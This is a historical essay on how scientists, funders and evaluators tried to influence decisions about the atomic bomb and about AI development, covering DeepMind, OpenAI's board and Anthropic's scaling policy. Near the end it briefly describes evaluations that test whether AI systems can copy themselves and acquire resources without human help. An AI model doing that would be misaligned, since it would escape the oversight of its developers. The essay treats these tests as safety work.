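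Szilard then threatened to publish research on how to make a chain reaction with graphite and uranium. He submitted a paper on it to a physics journal in February 1940, and Einstein wrote to Sachs that it would be published unless the government took an interest. Sachs told Roosevelt, who asked for another committee meeting, and officials asked Szilard to delay publication.

This got the scientists a hearing but not much trust. Briggs appointed Szilard, Fermi and Wigner to a technical subcommittee and dissolved it at its first meeting. He feared that if the project failed, Congress would ask why the government had spent so much on the advice of people who weren't long-time citizens. By Szilard's account, this held up the work for six months. Columbia eventually received a $40,000 contract, and Szilard joined its payroll in November 1940.

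The letter probably caused Roosevelt to set up the committee when he did. The Navy had heard much the same science that year and done nothing, whereas Roosevelt acted within eight days of seeing Sachs. The main alternative explanation is that the war had made a German bomb a more urgent worry by October than it had been in July.

### Who started the bomb project

Popular accounts, such as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), credit the letter with leading to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. But the historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014) that the project might have gone much the same way without the letter. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and something like the uranium committee might have formed anyway. By early 1941, the committee had concluded that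 a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely any time soon.

A British government committee, codenamed MAUD, had been studying whether anyone could build an atomic bomb during the war. Its draft report reached Washington in July 1941. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years.

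The draft went to Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* calls it the most influential study of whether a bomb was feasible. It was influential partly because Bush, his deputy James Conant and Roosevelt thought highly of its authors. Britain wanted American help, so it had an interest in making a bomb sound practical. But other experts could check the physics, and Bush asked a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton to do so.

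Vannevar Bush briefed Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941, before Compton's committee had reported. He described the British findings, the likely cost and the uncertainties. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to go as fast as possible with research but to come back before starting production. Compton's committee confirmed the basic British conclusions in November, though it gave a much wider range for the amount of uranium-235 a bomb would need, 2 to 100 kilograms. Roosevelt returned the committee's findings in January 1942 with a handwritten note that began "V. B. OK".

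This is strong evidence of influence. Days before the British draft arrived, Bush had read a disappointing American report on the same question. He took the British findings to Roosevelt within three months. Roosevelt approved the faster work two months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, so America's entry into the war can't explain that decision. In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (March 1942), Bush traced the faster work to the October meeting.

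Mark Oliphant's influence is harder to measure. He was a physicist whom the British sent over to make sure the Americans had understood their argument. Wellerstein says that Oliphant and his colleagues got Bush's attention in late 1941, but Bush had been able to read the British argument since July. Oliphant may have made Bush act sooner without telling him anything new.

In December 1942 Bush asked for at least $315 million (*Present Status and Future Program*, 1942), more than 50,000 times the first $6,000. But Einstein's letter deserves some credit for the work on plutonium, which was used in the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. The MAUD committee had dismissed plutonium as a route to a bomb, but it forms in the kind of chain reaction that Szilard and Fermi were studying at Columbia, partly with the uranium committee's money. *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, a study of what might have happened otherwise,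 traces a slow sequence of events from the letter to Hiroshima. That sequence did happen, but many other people had to act to keep it going.

Wellerstein attributes the letter's fame to the US government, which inserted it into many early copies of the Smyth Report after the war. The bomb was easier to defend if even Einstein, a well-known pacifist, had thought it necessary. Officials therefore had a reason to exaggerate an adviser's influence on them.

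### Bohr's proposal to consult the Soviet Union

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943 and learned about the bomb project when he reached England. He was soon less worried about whether the bomb would work than about what would happen afterwards. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, explained Bohr's reasoning in a 1964 talk, which Meade (2023) edited for publication in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

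Bohr expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war. He thought each side would then race to build bombs, and that new methods would make bombs easier to produce, so the American and British lead wouldn't last. In a memorandum of July 1944, which he quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), he warned that any temporary advantage might be "outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security".

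Preventing a race would require international control, and control would require countries to open their laboratories and factories to one another. Bohr knew this would be very hard for the Soviet government to accept. He thought the best chance was to raise the subject while the countries were still allies and nobody had a bomb, because once the United States had one, an invitation to cooperate would look like a threat.

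According to Oppenheimer, Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk about the future with Stalin, or with someone who had Stalin's authority. Bohr was not proposing to give Stalin the design. Oppenheimer admired Bohr and thought that leaders should have listened to him, but conceded that nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour offered any hope of success. Bohr argued that an early approach might change how the Soviet government behaved. The talk might also have revealed less than it seemed to, since British discussions of the MAUD report had probably already alerted Soviet intelligence, according to the Department of Energy's history.

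Bohr had allies close to both leaders. In London he won over Sir John Anderson, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who oversaw the British atomic project, codenamed Tube Alloys. In Washington the Danish ambassador put him back in touch with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of Roosevelt. Frankfurter spoke to Roosevelt early in 1944 and came away encouraged. Anderson raised the subject with Churchill, who was displeased.

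Bohr flew to London in April to tell Anderson that Roosevelt was interested. He met Churchill in May, and the meeting went badly. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had not prepared him, and Bohr, who was notoriously hard to follow, had little chance to speak. The blogger johnw says in *the thinkability of nuclear weapons 2b7* that Churchill kept Bohr waiting for five weeks and then gave him half of the promised hour.

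Bohr tried to repair the damage in a letter of 22 May (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*, 1944). He worried that he had given Churchill the wrong impression of a confidential conversation in Washington, and he passed on a message from Frankfurter that Roosevelt hoped to work with Churchill on the bomb's consequences. Churchill thus learned Roosevelt's opinion third-hand. Bohr compared atomic scientists with alchemists and referred vaguely to "an eventual competition", but he did not mention the Soviet Union or ask Churchill to do anything.

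Roosevelt was friendlier when he saw Bohr in late August 1944, and Oppenheimer remembered Bohr as enormously encouraged afterwards. On 7 September Bohr sent Roosevelt another letter, suggesting that scientists who knew one another could help prepare for talks between governments, as American and Soviet scientists would later try to do in unofficial meetings. Oppenheimer thought this letter might have done harm.

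Less than two weeks later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a short record of what they had agreed. Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* gives all three points:

1. They rejected a suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the project with a view to international control. The bomb would stay secret and might, "after mature consideration", be used against Japan, with a warning that more would follow until Japan surrendered.
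2. Britain and the United States would continue to work together on atomic energy after the war.
3. Officials would make enquiries about Bohr and ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

The first point misstates what Bohr wanted, which was a private conversation with one ally. The third shows how badly his effort had gone. Bohr had received a letter inviting him to Russia and had told the British about it. Oppenheimer describes Bohr's reply as cautious but friendly. The exchange could have contributed to the suspicion of him, though the Hyde Park record gives no reasons.

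On 22 September Roosevelt questioned Bush and Cherwell about Bohr at the White House. Bush (1944) wrote in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that Roosevelt was "very much disturbed" about security and wanted to know whether people trusted Bohr and how Frankfurter had found out about the bomb. Both advisers defended Bohr. But Bush thought Bohr wanted to reveal the bomb at once, threaten Germany with it, and have Britain and America jointly control it and keep the peace. If Oppenheimer was right, this was nearly the opposite of Bohr's argument, and Roosevelt's most important scientific adviser had misunderstood it.

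It isn't clear whether Roosevelt ever agreed with Bohr. Churchill may have changed Roosevelt's mind at Hyde Park, or Roosevelt may only have been polite to Bohr in August. The second is plausible because, according to Bush's memo, Roosevelt had apparently pretended not to know what Frankfurter was talking about. A warm reception from Roosevelt was therefore poor evidence that an adviser had persuaded him.

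Bush had difficulty advising Roosevelt too. He worried that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, but he couldn't say so in front of Cherwell. The next day he complained that Roosevelt was settling postwar policy without his normal advisers, who should "insist upon giving their advice even if it is not called for" (Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944)). When Roosevelt died in April 1945, senior American officials had no authenticated copy of the Hyde Park agreement. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for one (note to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*).

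### The advice of 1945

Germany was close to defeat by the spring of 1945, and some scientists who had joined the project to beat Hitler to the bomb began to question using it on Japan. In March, as he had in 1939, Szilard persuaded Einstein to sign a letter to Roosevelt. It asked the president to meet Szilard, but Roosevelt died before acting on it. The staff of his successor, Harry Truman, sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who would soon become Secretary of State. Szilard gave Byrnes a memorandum, which he later published alongside his article *To Stalin*, but failed to persuade him.

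By then Stimson had created the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb. Its Scientific Panel had four physicists: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

Ten days later, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory finished a report arguing against this. James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, chaired the group, and Szilard was a member. The Franck Report makes a case close to Bohr's, that other countries would learn to build the bomb within years and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that international control required. It proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington but missed Stimson. Compton left it for Stimson with a covering note objecting that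 it did not take into account the lives that using the bomb might save.

The Interim Committee asked the Scientific Panel whether a demonstration could work. On 16 June the panel replied that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. It also recommended telling the main allies, including the Soviet Union, about the bomb before it was used and inviting their views on future cooperation. In his 1964 talk, Oppenheimer recalled the advice about the allies but left out the advice to use the bomb, which is now better known.

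Szilard turned to a petition. In the first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, dated 3 July, he opposed using the bomb at that stage of the war. He softened it to win more signatures. In the final version, dated 17 July, he and 69 other signatories asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved.

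The scientists disagreed about what should replace an attack. In a draft cover letter for the petition, held by the UC San Diego Library, Szilard acknowledged that people worried about an arms race could reasonably want either an early or a late demonstration. In July, Compton had 150 of the Chicago scientists polled, and the largest share, 46 percent, chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. An official could read that result as support for bombing a city or for avoiding it.

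Szilard sent the petition through official channels. It reached General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, who held it until 1 August before passing it to Stimson's office. By then the army had issued its order of 25 July to use the bombs, and Truman was still on his way back from Europe. He almost certainly did not see the petition before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

### Why the results differed

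Szilard's failure with the Navy and his success through Sachs suggest that the messenger mattered in 1939. But Einstein's name did not help Szilard in 1945, and Bohr's meetings with two leaders left him worse off. An influential friend could even do harm. In 1939 Sachs could speak freely because physicists had published most of what they knew about fission. By 1944 the project was secret, so when Frankfurter brought Roosevelt a message about the bomb, he also revealed that someone had told him about it.

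The requests differed in how far they committed a leader. Einstein asked for a contact between the government and the physicists, and for help raising money. Bush asked for research first and left the decision on production for later, so Roosevelt could stop if the results were poor. Bohr wanted Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the bomb, which he couldn't have taken back and which would have gained him only a chance of an agreement.

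But cost alone can't explain the pattern, because Roosevelt's government went on to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the bomb. Roosevelt wanted to keep Hitler from getting one first, and Einstein and Bush were helping him do that. Bohr and Franck, however, asked leaders to give up part of an advantage they valued. Groves told Stimson in April 1945 that the bomb should shorten the war, and that the country's future would be much safer if it kept its lead (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945). In July, Churchill remarked that news of the first successful test had made Truman much firmer with the Russians, according to Stimson's diary in the State Department's *Editor's Note*.

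The Scientific Panel's advice offers the clearest comparison, because the same four people supported military use and advised consulting the allies in the same memo. The Interim Committee had already recommended military use, so the panel's support probably changed little. The advice to consult the allies was new. The committee accepted it on 21 June, but at the Potsdam conference in July Truman only walked over to Stalin and mentioned a powerful new weapon. Stalin wished him luck with it, and they did not discuss control.

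Timing hurt the Franck Report and the petition, which both came after the Interim Committee's recommendation, but it doesn't explain Bohr's failure, because he met Churchill and Roosevelt a year before the first test. His ideas had more influence on other physicists. Oppenheimer drew on them when he helped write a 1946 American plan for international control, though the negotiations over it failed. Bohr kept trying in private, and in 1948 he argued for openness to George Marshall, then Secretary of State. Marshall didn't adopt the idea, and in 1950 Bohr published an open letter to the United Nations instead.

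## Funders who sought influence over DeepMind and OpenAI, 2010–2023

By 2010 some people who worried about AI had fortunes of their own, unlike the physicists of 1939, who had to ask governments for money. They could buy shares or board seats in the organisations trying to build AI. Their money got them access, and at OpenAI it got one funder formal authority, but it is much harder to find a decision that the money changed.

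### How DeepMind's founders reached Peter Thiel

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, was looking for money to start DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any mental task a person can. Few investors took this seriously. Hassabis hoped to win over Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley billionaire who funded the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake humans. *DeepMind and Google*, by the journalist Hal Hodson, reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the summit, and that he gave his talk there mostly to get a minute with Thiel.

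According to Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) in *Ego, fear and money*, Hassabis and Thiel were introduced by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who warned that AI might wipe out humanity. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess. Sebastian Mallaby, who published a biography of Hassabis in 2026, describes the pitch in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. Hassabis talked to Thiel about the balance between the bishop and the knight and did not mention his company. Thiel then invited him home, where Hassabis explained DeepMind.

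Thiel and his venture firm invested £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised. As far as anyone has reported, they did not ask for caution in return. In 2009 Thiel had said he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of the new technology taking too long to arrive.

Thiel's money may still have mattered more than any later funder's. Mallaby says Hassabis had no alternative, because nobody else would back an AI company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. If so, Yudkowsky's introduction helped to start one of the leading AGI developers, even though he feared AGI.

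Elon Musk met Hassabis about two years later, at a conference that Thiel's fund organised. Musk explained that people could escape disasters on Earth by settling Mars, and Hassabis replied that intelligent machines could follow them there. Musk hadn't thought of this, and he soon invested. According to AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017), he later said he had wanted to stay informed about AI's progress. By Mallaby's account, he also tried to buy the whole company, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk didn't have the computers.

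### Tallinn's plan to displace other investors

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, invested in AI because he was afraid of it. He had been sceptical of the danger until he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours in March 2009. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), he says he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he says he also wanted influence in organisations that he thought might take too much risk.

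Tallinn's fund missed DeepMind's first funding round, though people sometimes describe him as one of the company's original backers. He corrected this description in a comment on an online post called *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. His fund joined the next two rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company, which would have been worth roughly $6.5 million at the price Google later paid. He also sat on DeepMind's board.

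Tallinn's money could displace someone else's only if DeepMind would have sold those shares anyway. Otherwise it paid for more AI research. Even if he took an indifferent investor's place, a 1 percent stake did not let him decide anything. He still had to persuade the founders, who already said they worried about AI.

By April 2023 Tallinn believed the strategy had been bound to fail from the start. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor, complaining that people in the industry worried in private but avoided acting on their concerns in public. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had recently published an open letter asking developers to pause for six months. Anthropic and the other AI labs he had funded did not sign it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

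Anthropic is a better test of Tallinn's influence than DeepMind, because he led its $124 million funding round. He had mixed feelings, since even a careful company would add to the competition. He didn't take a board seat, but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and shared his worries.

Tallinn still called Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, and said it had held back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. But he did not claim to have caused the delay. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it neglected safety, so they might well have waited without him. By then he had turned to governments, and wanted them to limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model.

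### The ethics board that Google promised

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for roughly $650 million. Hassabis and his co-founders had insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI. According to Metz and colleagues, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout but refused these conditions.

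The founders gave up money, which suggests that they meant what they asked for. Mallaby tells a different story about Facebook, in which Hassabis tested Zuckerberg over dinner by bringing up augmented reality and 3-D printing. Zuckerberg was as excited about them as he was about AI, so Hassabis concluded that he wasn't serious. Both accounts could be true. *Book review*, a summary of Mallaby's book on the website LessWrong, says that Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board.

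The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, and they used it to get a contract. Hodson reports that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers, that gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that this was a solid legal protection, not a cosmetic concession. But AGI did not exist yet, so the agreement apparently gave the board no control over the systems DeepMind was building.

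DeepMind's oversight board first met on 14 August 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, attended. They had fallen out a few weeks earlier at Musk's birthday party, where Page looked forward to a future in which people merged with machines and the best kind of intelligence won. Musk thought this would mean the end of humanity. By the end of the year he had co-founded OpenAI, a competitor to DeepMind.

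The board's membership was still secret when Hodson wrote about it, around five years after the sale. A source told him that all three of DeepMind's founders were on it, which is hard to reconcile with the board being independent. DeepMind refused to answer his detailed questions about the agreement. There is no public evidence that the board ever changed a decision.

DeepMind's second oversight panel, for its health division, did not last either. Suleyman created it because the division needed access to hospital patients' records. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, which took over DeepMind's health work, and the panel closed.

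The founders also spent years negotiating with Google to make DeepMind legally independent. They thought that no single company should control very powerful AI, so one idea was to give DeepMind the kind of legal structure that non-profits have. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks.

DeepMind's accounts help explain why they failed. It lost £282 million in 2017, and its sole owner, Google's parent company Alphabet, could afford to cover such losses. Hassabis's main advantage was the loyalty of his researchers. Hodson points out that Google would rather have them work for DeepMind than for Facebook or Apple. This gave Google a reason to treat Hassabis well and leave his research alone, but Google could do both without giving up ownership.

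Mallaby nevertheless considers the sale a victory, because Hassabis got Google to spend nearly a billion dollars a year on research in London. That is a fair way to judge a research lab's funding, but the founders had also wanted an outside check on AGI, and no one can show that they got one that worked. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Hassabis told Mallaby "this is war", and within months Google had merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain.

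### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

OpenAI started in late 2015 as a non-profit. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which funded work on global catastrophic risks, announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Under the deal, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy only about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger deal.

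Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit of funding OpenAI to come from the partnership rather than the money. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Because nobody could say in advance which problems would matter by then, it preferred a close relationship with a likely developer to any particular research project, and it saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two best candidates.

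Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He expected to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), close study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. OpenAI's leaders already seemed to agree with most of this. Open Philanthropy had disliked OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but by 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement. Karnofsky's role was therefore closer to the help for allies that Hall and Deardorff describe than to persuasion.

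Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties between the two organisations. The OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates largely because of its technical advisers' views. It did not say whether Amodei and Christiano were among the people it asked. If they were, OpenAI's own employees helped convince the funder that OpenAI was worth the money. On the other hand, people who lived with Karnofsky and shared his worries could probably tell him things that no outsider would hear.

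### Whether the funder paid with its good name

Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI gave Open Philanthropy the seat mainly in exchange for its endorsement. OpenAI's backers had pledged about $1 billion, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million was only 3 percent of its expected funds, and some people concluded that the seat was cheap. Hoffman reasoned instead that OpenAI hardly needed the money and must have wanted something else, most obviously a respected funder's support for its claim to be working on safety.

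Hoffman worried less about people who already followed AI safety than about those who would start a year later. By his count, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI more than all its other AI safety grants combined. He expected the newcomers to see this and take it as a sign that the experts approved.

One commenter replied that OpenAI was fully funded, had famous founders and was hiring everyone it wanted, so there was no evidence that it needed the endorsement. Another said she knew of nobody who treated the partnership as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety. Someone also pointed out that pledges are not cash, and that $30 million might be a large share of what OpenAI could actually spend. Hoffman answered that this would be no better, because Open Philanthropy would then be enlarging an organisation that he thought was making AI more dangerous.

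Musk, OpenAI's main funder in its early years, gave it $38 million, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was not much less. When Musk left in February 2018, after failing to take control, OpenAI urgently needed new financing, so it probably did need the grant, whatever its backers had pledged. This weakens Hoffman's case that $30 million was too low to be the whole price, but makes his other concern, that the grant helped OpenAI grow, more serious.

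Open Philanthropy's endorsement may still have helped OpenAI. The best evidence would be people who took jobs there because Open Philanthropy had backed it, but nobody seems to have counted them. A later defender of the grant thought that safety-minded employees had affected OpenAI far more than the $30 million did, both by improving its safety work and by speeding up its progress. But the same person doubted that most of those employees were there because of the grant.

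### What people have said about the seat's effect

In its 2017 write-up, Open Philanthropy said it planned to ask every year whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Outsiders' knowledge of the answer comes mostly from scattered later remarks.

In one online discussion, someone who had reviewed messages from the time of the grant and talked to Karnofsky replied that it is hard to show what any board would have done without a particular person's influence. The commenter said Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. They also thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and set up its for-profit company before 2019. If that is right, the grant slightly delayed OpenAI's commercial turn, which is not what its critics feared. But this is one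 person's guess, and they seem to have been close to the funder.

Another participant remembered hearing from an Open Philanthropy employee that the seat had led to good changes, but that confidentiality agreements kept the details secret. This is a common problem with board seats, because a director learns more than an outside critic but can publish less. Even a funder with influence may therefore be unable to prove it.

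Karnofsky later said in an interview that the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time, and that whether OpenAI had been bad for the world was highly debatable. One supporter credited the grant with OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for its safety staff, but Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier, and OpenAI had its own researchers who wanted the same thing.

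At least one major request to the board failed while Karnofsky was a director. In 2019 OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft. Dario Amodei thought the deal was making OpenAI too commercial, and he and other researchers asked the board to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, according to five people who spoke to Metz and colleagues. When this failed they left, and in 2021 a group of about 15 founded Anthropic. Karnofsky had an obvious conflict of interest, because he was close to both Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. How he responded to the request is not public.

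### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner joined the board later that year. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and was then at a Georgetown University research centre it funded. Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to OpenAI had run out, and it isn't clear whether Open Philanthropy had any say in her appointment. But she and Karnofsky had similar concerns about AI, and most accounts treat her as his successor.

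OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive but knew little about what the company was doing. In testimony for the 2026 trial, Toner said that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to not being told.

By Toner's account, the dismissal began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, contacted her privately with serious concerns about Altman. He had been thinking about them for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had also written a long memo for the independent directors, and much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person "and completely the opposite to another person"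 (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

On 17 November 2023, four directors dismissed Altman: Sutskever, Toner, Adam D'Angelo (who ran the website Quora) and Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur). In their public statement, they said little more than that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Toner later testified that they acted on a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty, rather than on any single event.

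The board had six members, and the other two were Altman and his ally Greg Brockman. The dismissal needed all four votes, so it would have failed if someone loyal to Altman had been in Toner's place. This is the clearest traceable effect of the seat Open Philanthropy first held, but only if Toner's appointment followed from Karnofsky's. Even then, it was Sutskever, not the funder, who started the effort to remove Altman, and he was on the board as one of OpenAI's founders.

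Altman returned within five days. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and large investors pressed the board to give in. Sutskever changed sides and signed the employees' letter. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes McCauley's departure as a resignation and CBS News says both women were ousted, but in practice her departure was a condition of ending the crisis.

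The trial testimony calls for some caution. Musk owns a competing AI company, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how his lawyers used statements by Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Toner and McCauley had their own decision to defend, and Murati and Sutskever have since founded AI companies. But Sutskever also estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). His criticism is more believable because damaging the company's chief executive could cost him a great deal.

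Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying its non-profit mission. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict did not settle whether the directors were right.

### Authority without trust

OpenAI's directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not make employees work for his replacement. Employees could take their knowledge to Microsoft, which also supplied the computers OpenAI relied on. If they had all left, the directors would still have controlled the charity but would have had no research staff to carry out its mission.

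The directors had listened to private advice for weeks, but they told almost nobody about the plan beforehand. They had reason to fear that Altman would rally his supporters if he heard of it. Employees and investors therefore learned of the decision before they had heard any argument for it. The directors then had no time to persuade anyone else, and they never gave employees and investors a full explanation that week.

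The employees' revolt doesn't prove that they thought Altman was honest. Some may have trusted him, and some may have signed the letter because everyone around them had. Others may have wanted the money from an upcoming sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion and was unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart. The directors would have faced the same threat whatever the employees' motives.

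OpenAI's directors used their legal independence to dismiss a chief executive whose staff were willing to leave with him. At DeepMind, Hassabis had the loyalty of his researchers but no legal independence.

A funder who buys a board seat gets a vote, but that doesn't make people at the organization loyal to the funder. Karnofsky's weekly visits might have earned him some loyalty, but it did not pass to Toner. She joined the board four years after the grant, when OpenAI had Microsoft's money and no longer needed Open Philanthropy's. By 2023 she could not back a warning with a threat to withdraw support, and few employees had any reason to take her word over Altman's.

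## Evaluators and safety staff who advised AI developers, 2023–2026

In 2023, two years after he left OpenAI's board, Holden Karnofsky helped an evaluator called ARC Evals develop the idea of a scaling policy and pitch it to AI companies. Neither he nor ARC Evals could make a company adopt one, but by early 2026 twelve developers had, and California and New York had passed laws requiring something similar. By then Karnofsky worked for Anthropic, where he led the rewrite that removed the promise to pause from its policy.

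### What ARC Evals proposed

ARC Evals, which soon renamed itself METR, studied whether AI systems could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposes that developers decide in advance which capabilities they could not yet handle safely, and test for them during training. If those capabilities appear before the right protections are in place, the developer should stop training until they are. Developers should also let outsiders check that they are keeping to the plan.

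One of METR's examples is a system that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would need safeguards to stop users from getting such help, and security strong enough to keep thieves from copying the system. It could not let anyone, including its own staff, use the system without the safeguards. If the security were too weak, the developer would have to secure the system as well as it could and stop developing similar systems until the security improved.

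Most warnings about AI depend on the listener accepting that the danger is large. But a chief executive who thought it was small could still adopt a scaling policy, because he would expect the tests to find nothing. METR wanted scaling policies to appeal both to people who favoured a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry.

METR also suggested an exception. If competitors were scaling dangerously and a developer had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation, the developer might in some cases continue scaling. It would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Some readers worried that METR was offering all this as a substitute for regulation, and a month later METR edited the page to make clear that it wasn't.

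### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its proposal, so the important conversations had already happened in private. Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals in the policy for "substantial advice and collaboration", and its announcement of the policy credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired it.

Anthropic sorted AI systems into safety levels, loosely modelled on the American rules for handling dangerous biological materials. It put its Claude 2 system at level 2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but posed no real risk of catastrophe yet. A level 3 system would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or would succeed at half of a set of tasks meant to reveal early signs of self-replication. Anthropic promised that before training a level 3 system, it would make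 its security good enough that criminal or terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal the system.

The tests had to detect a dangerous system before Anthropic finished building it. Anthropic planned to run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It aimed to set each test so that a system would trigger it at a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. In the worst case, a system would fall just short of triggering one test, and its effective compute would then quadruple before the next. It would then have about two thirds of the dangerous amount, and Anthropic could still stop in time. If the protections for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were.

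Anthropic credited ARC Evals at the time, and Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also recalls pitching the idea with METR that year. This is better evidence of influence than most advisers can offer, though Anthropic stood to gain from sharing the credit, since a safety policy looks more serious if an independent evaluator helped with it. Anthropic would probably have published some safety rules anyway, because its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety and it had made voluntary commitments to the White House in July. The advice more plausibly explains why those rules included a promise to stop that depended on the result of a test. Anthropic also consulted ARC Evals on the self-replication tests, and separately consulted researchers at RAND, a think tank, on security.

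ARC Evals had unusually good access. METR credits much of the thinking behind scaling policies to Paul Christiano, a former housemate of Karnofsky and of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Karnofsky was also Amodei's brother-in-law. An evaluator with the same idea but without such ties might have waited much longer for a meeting.

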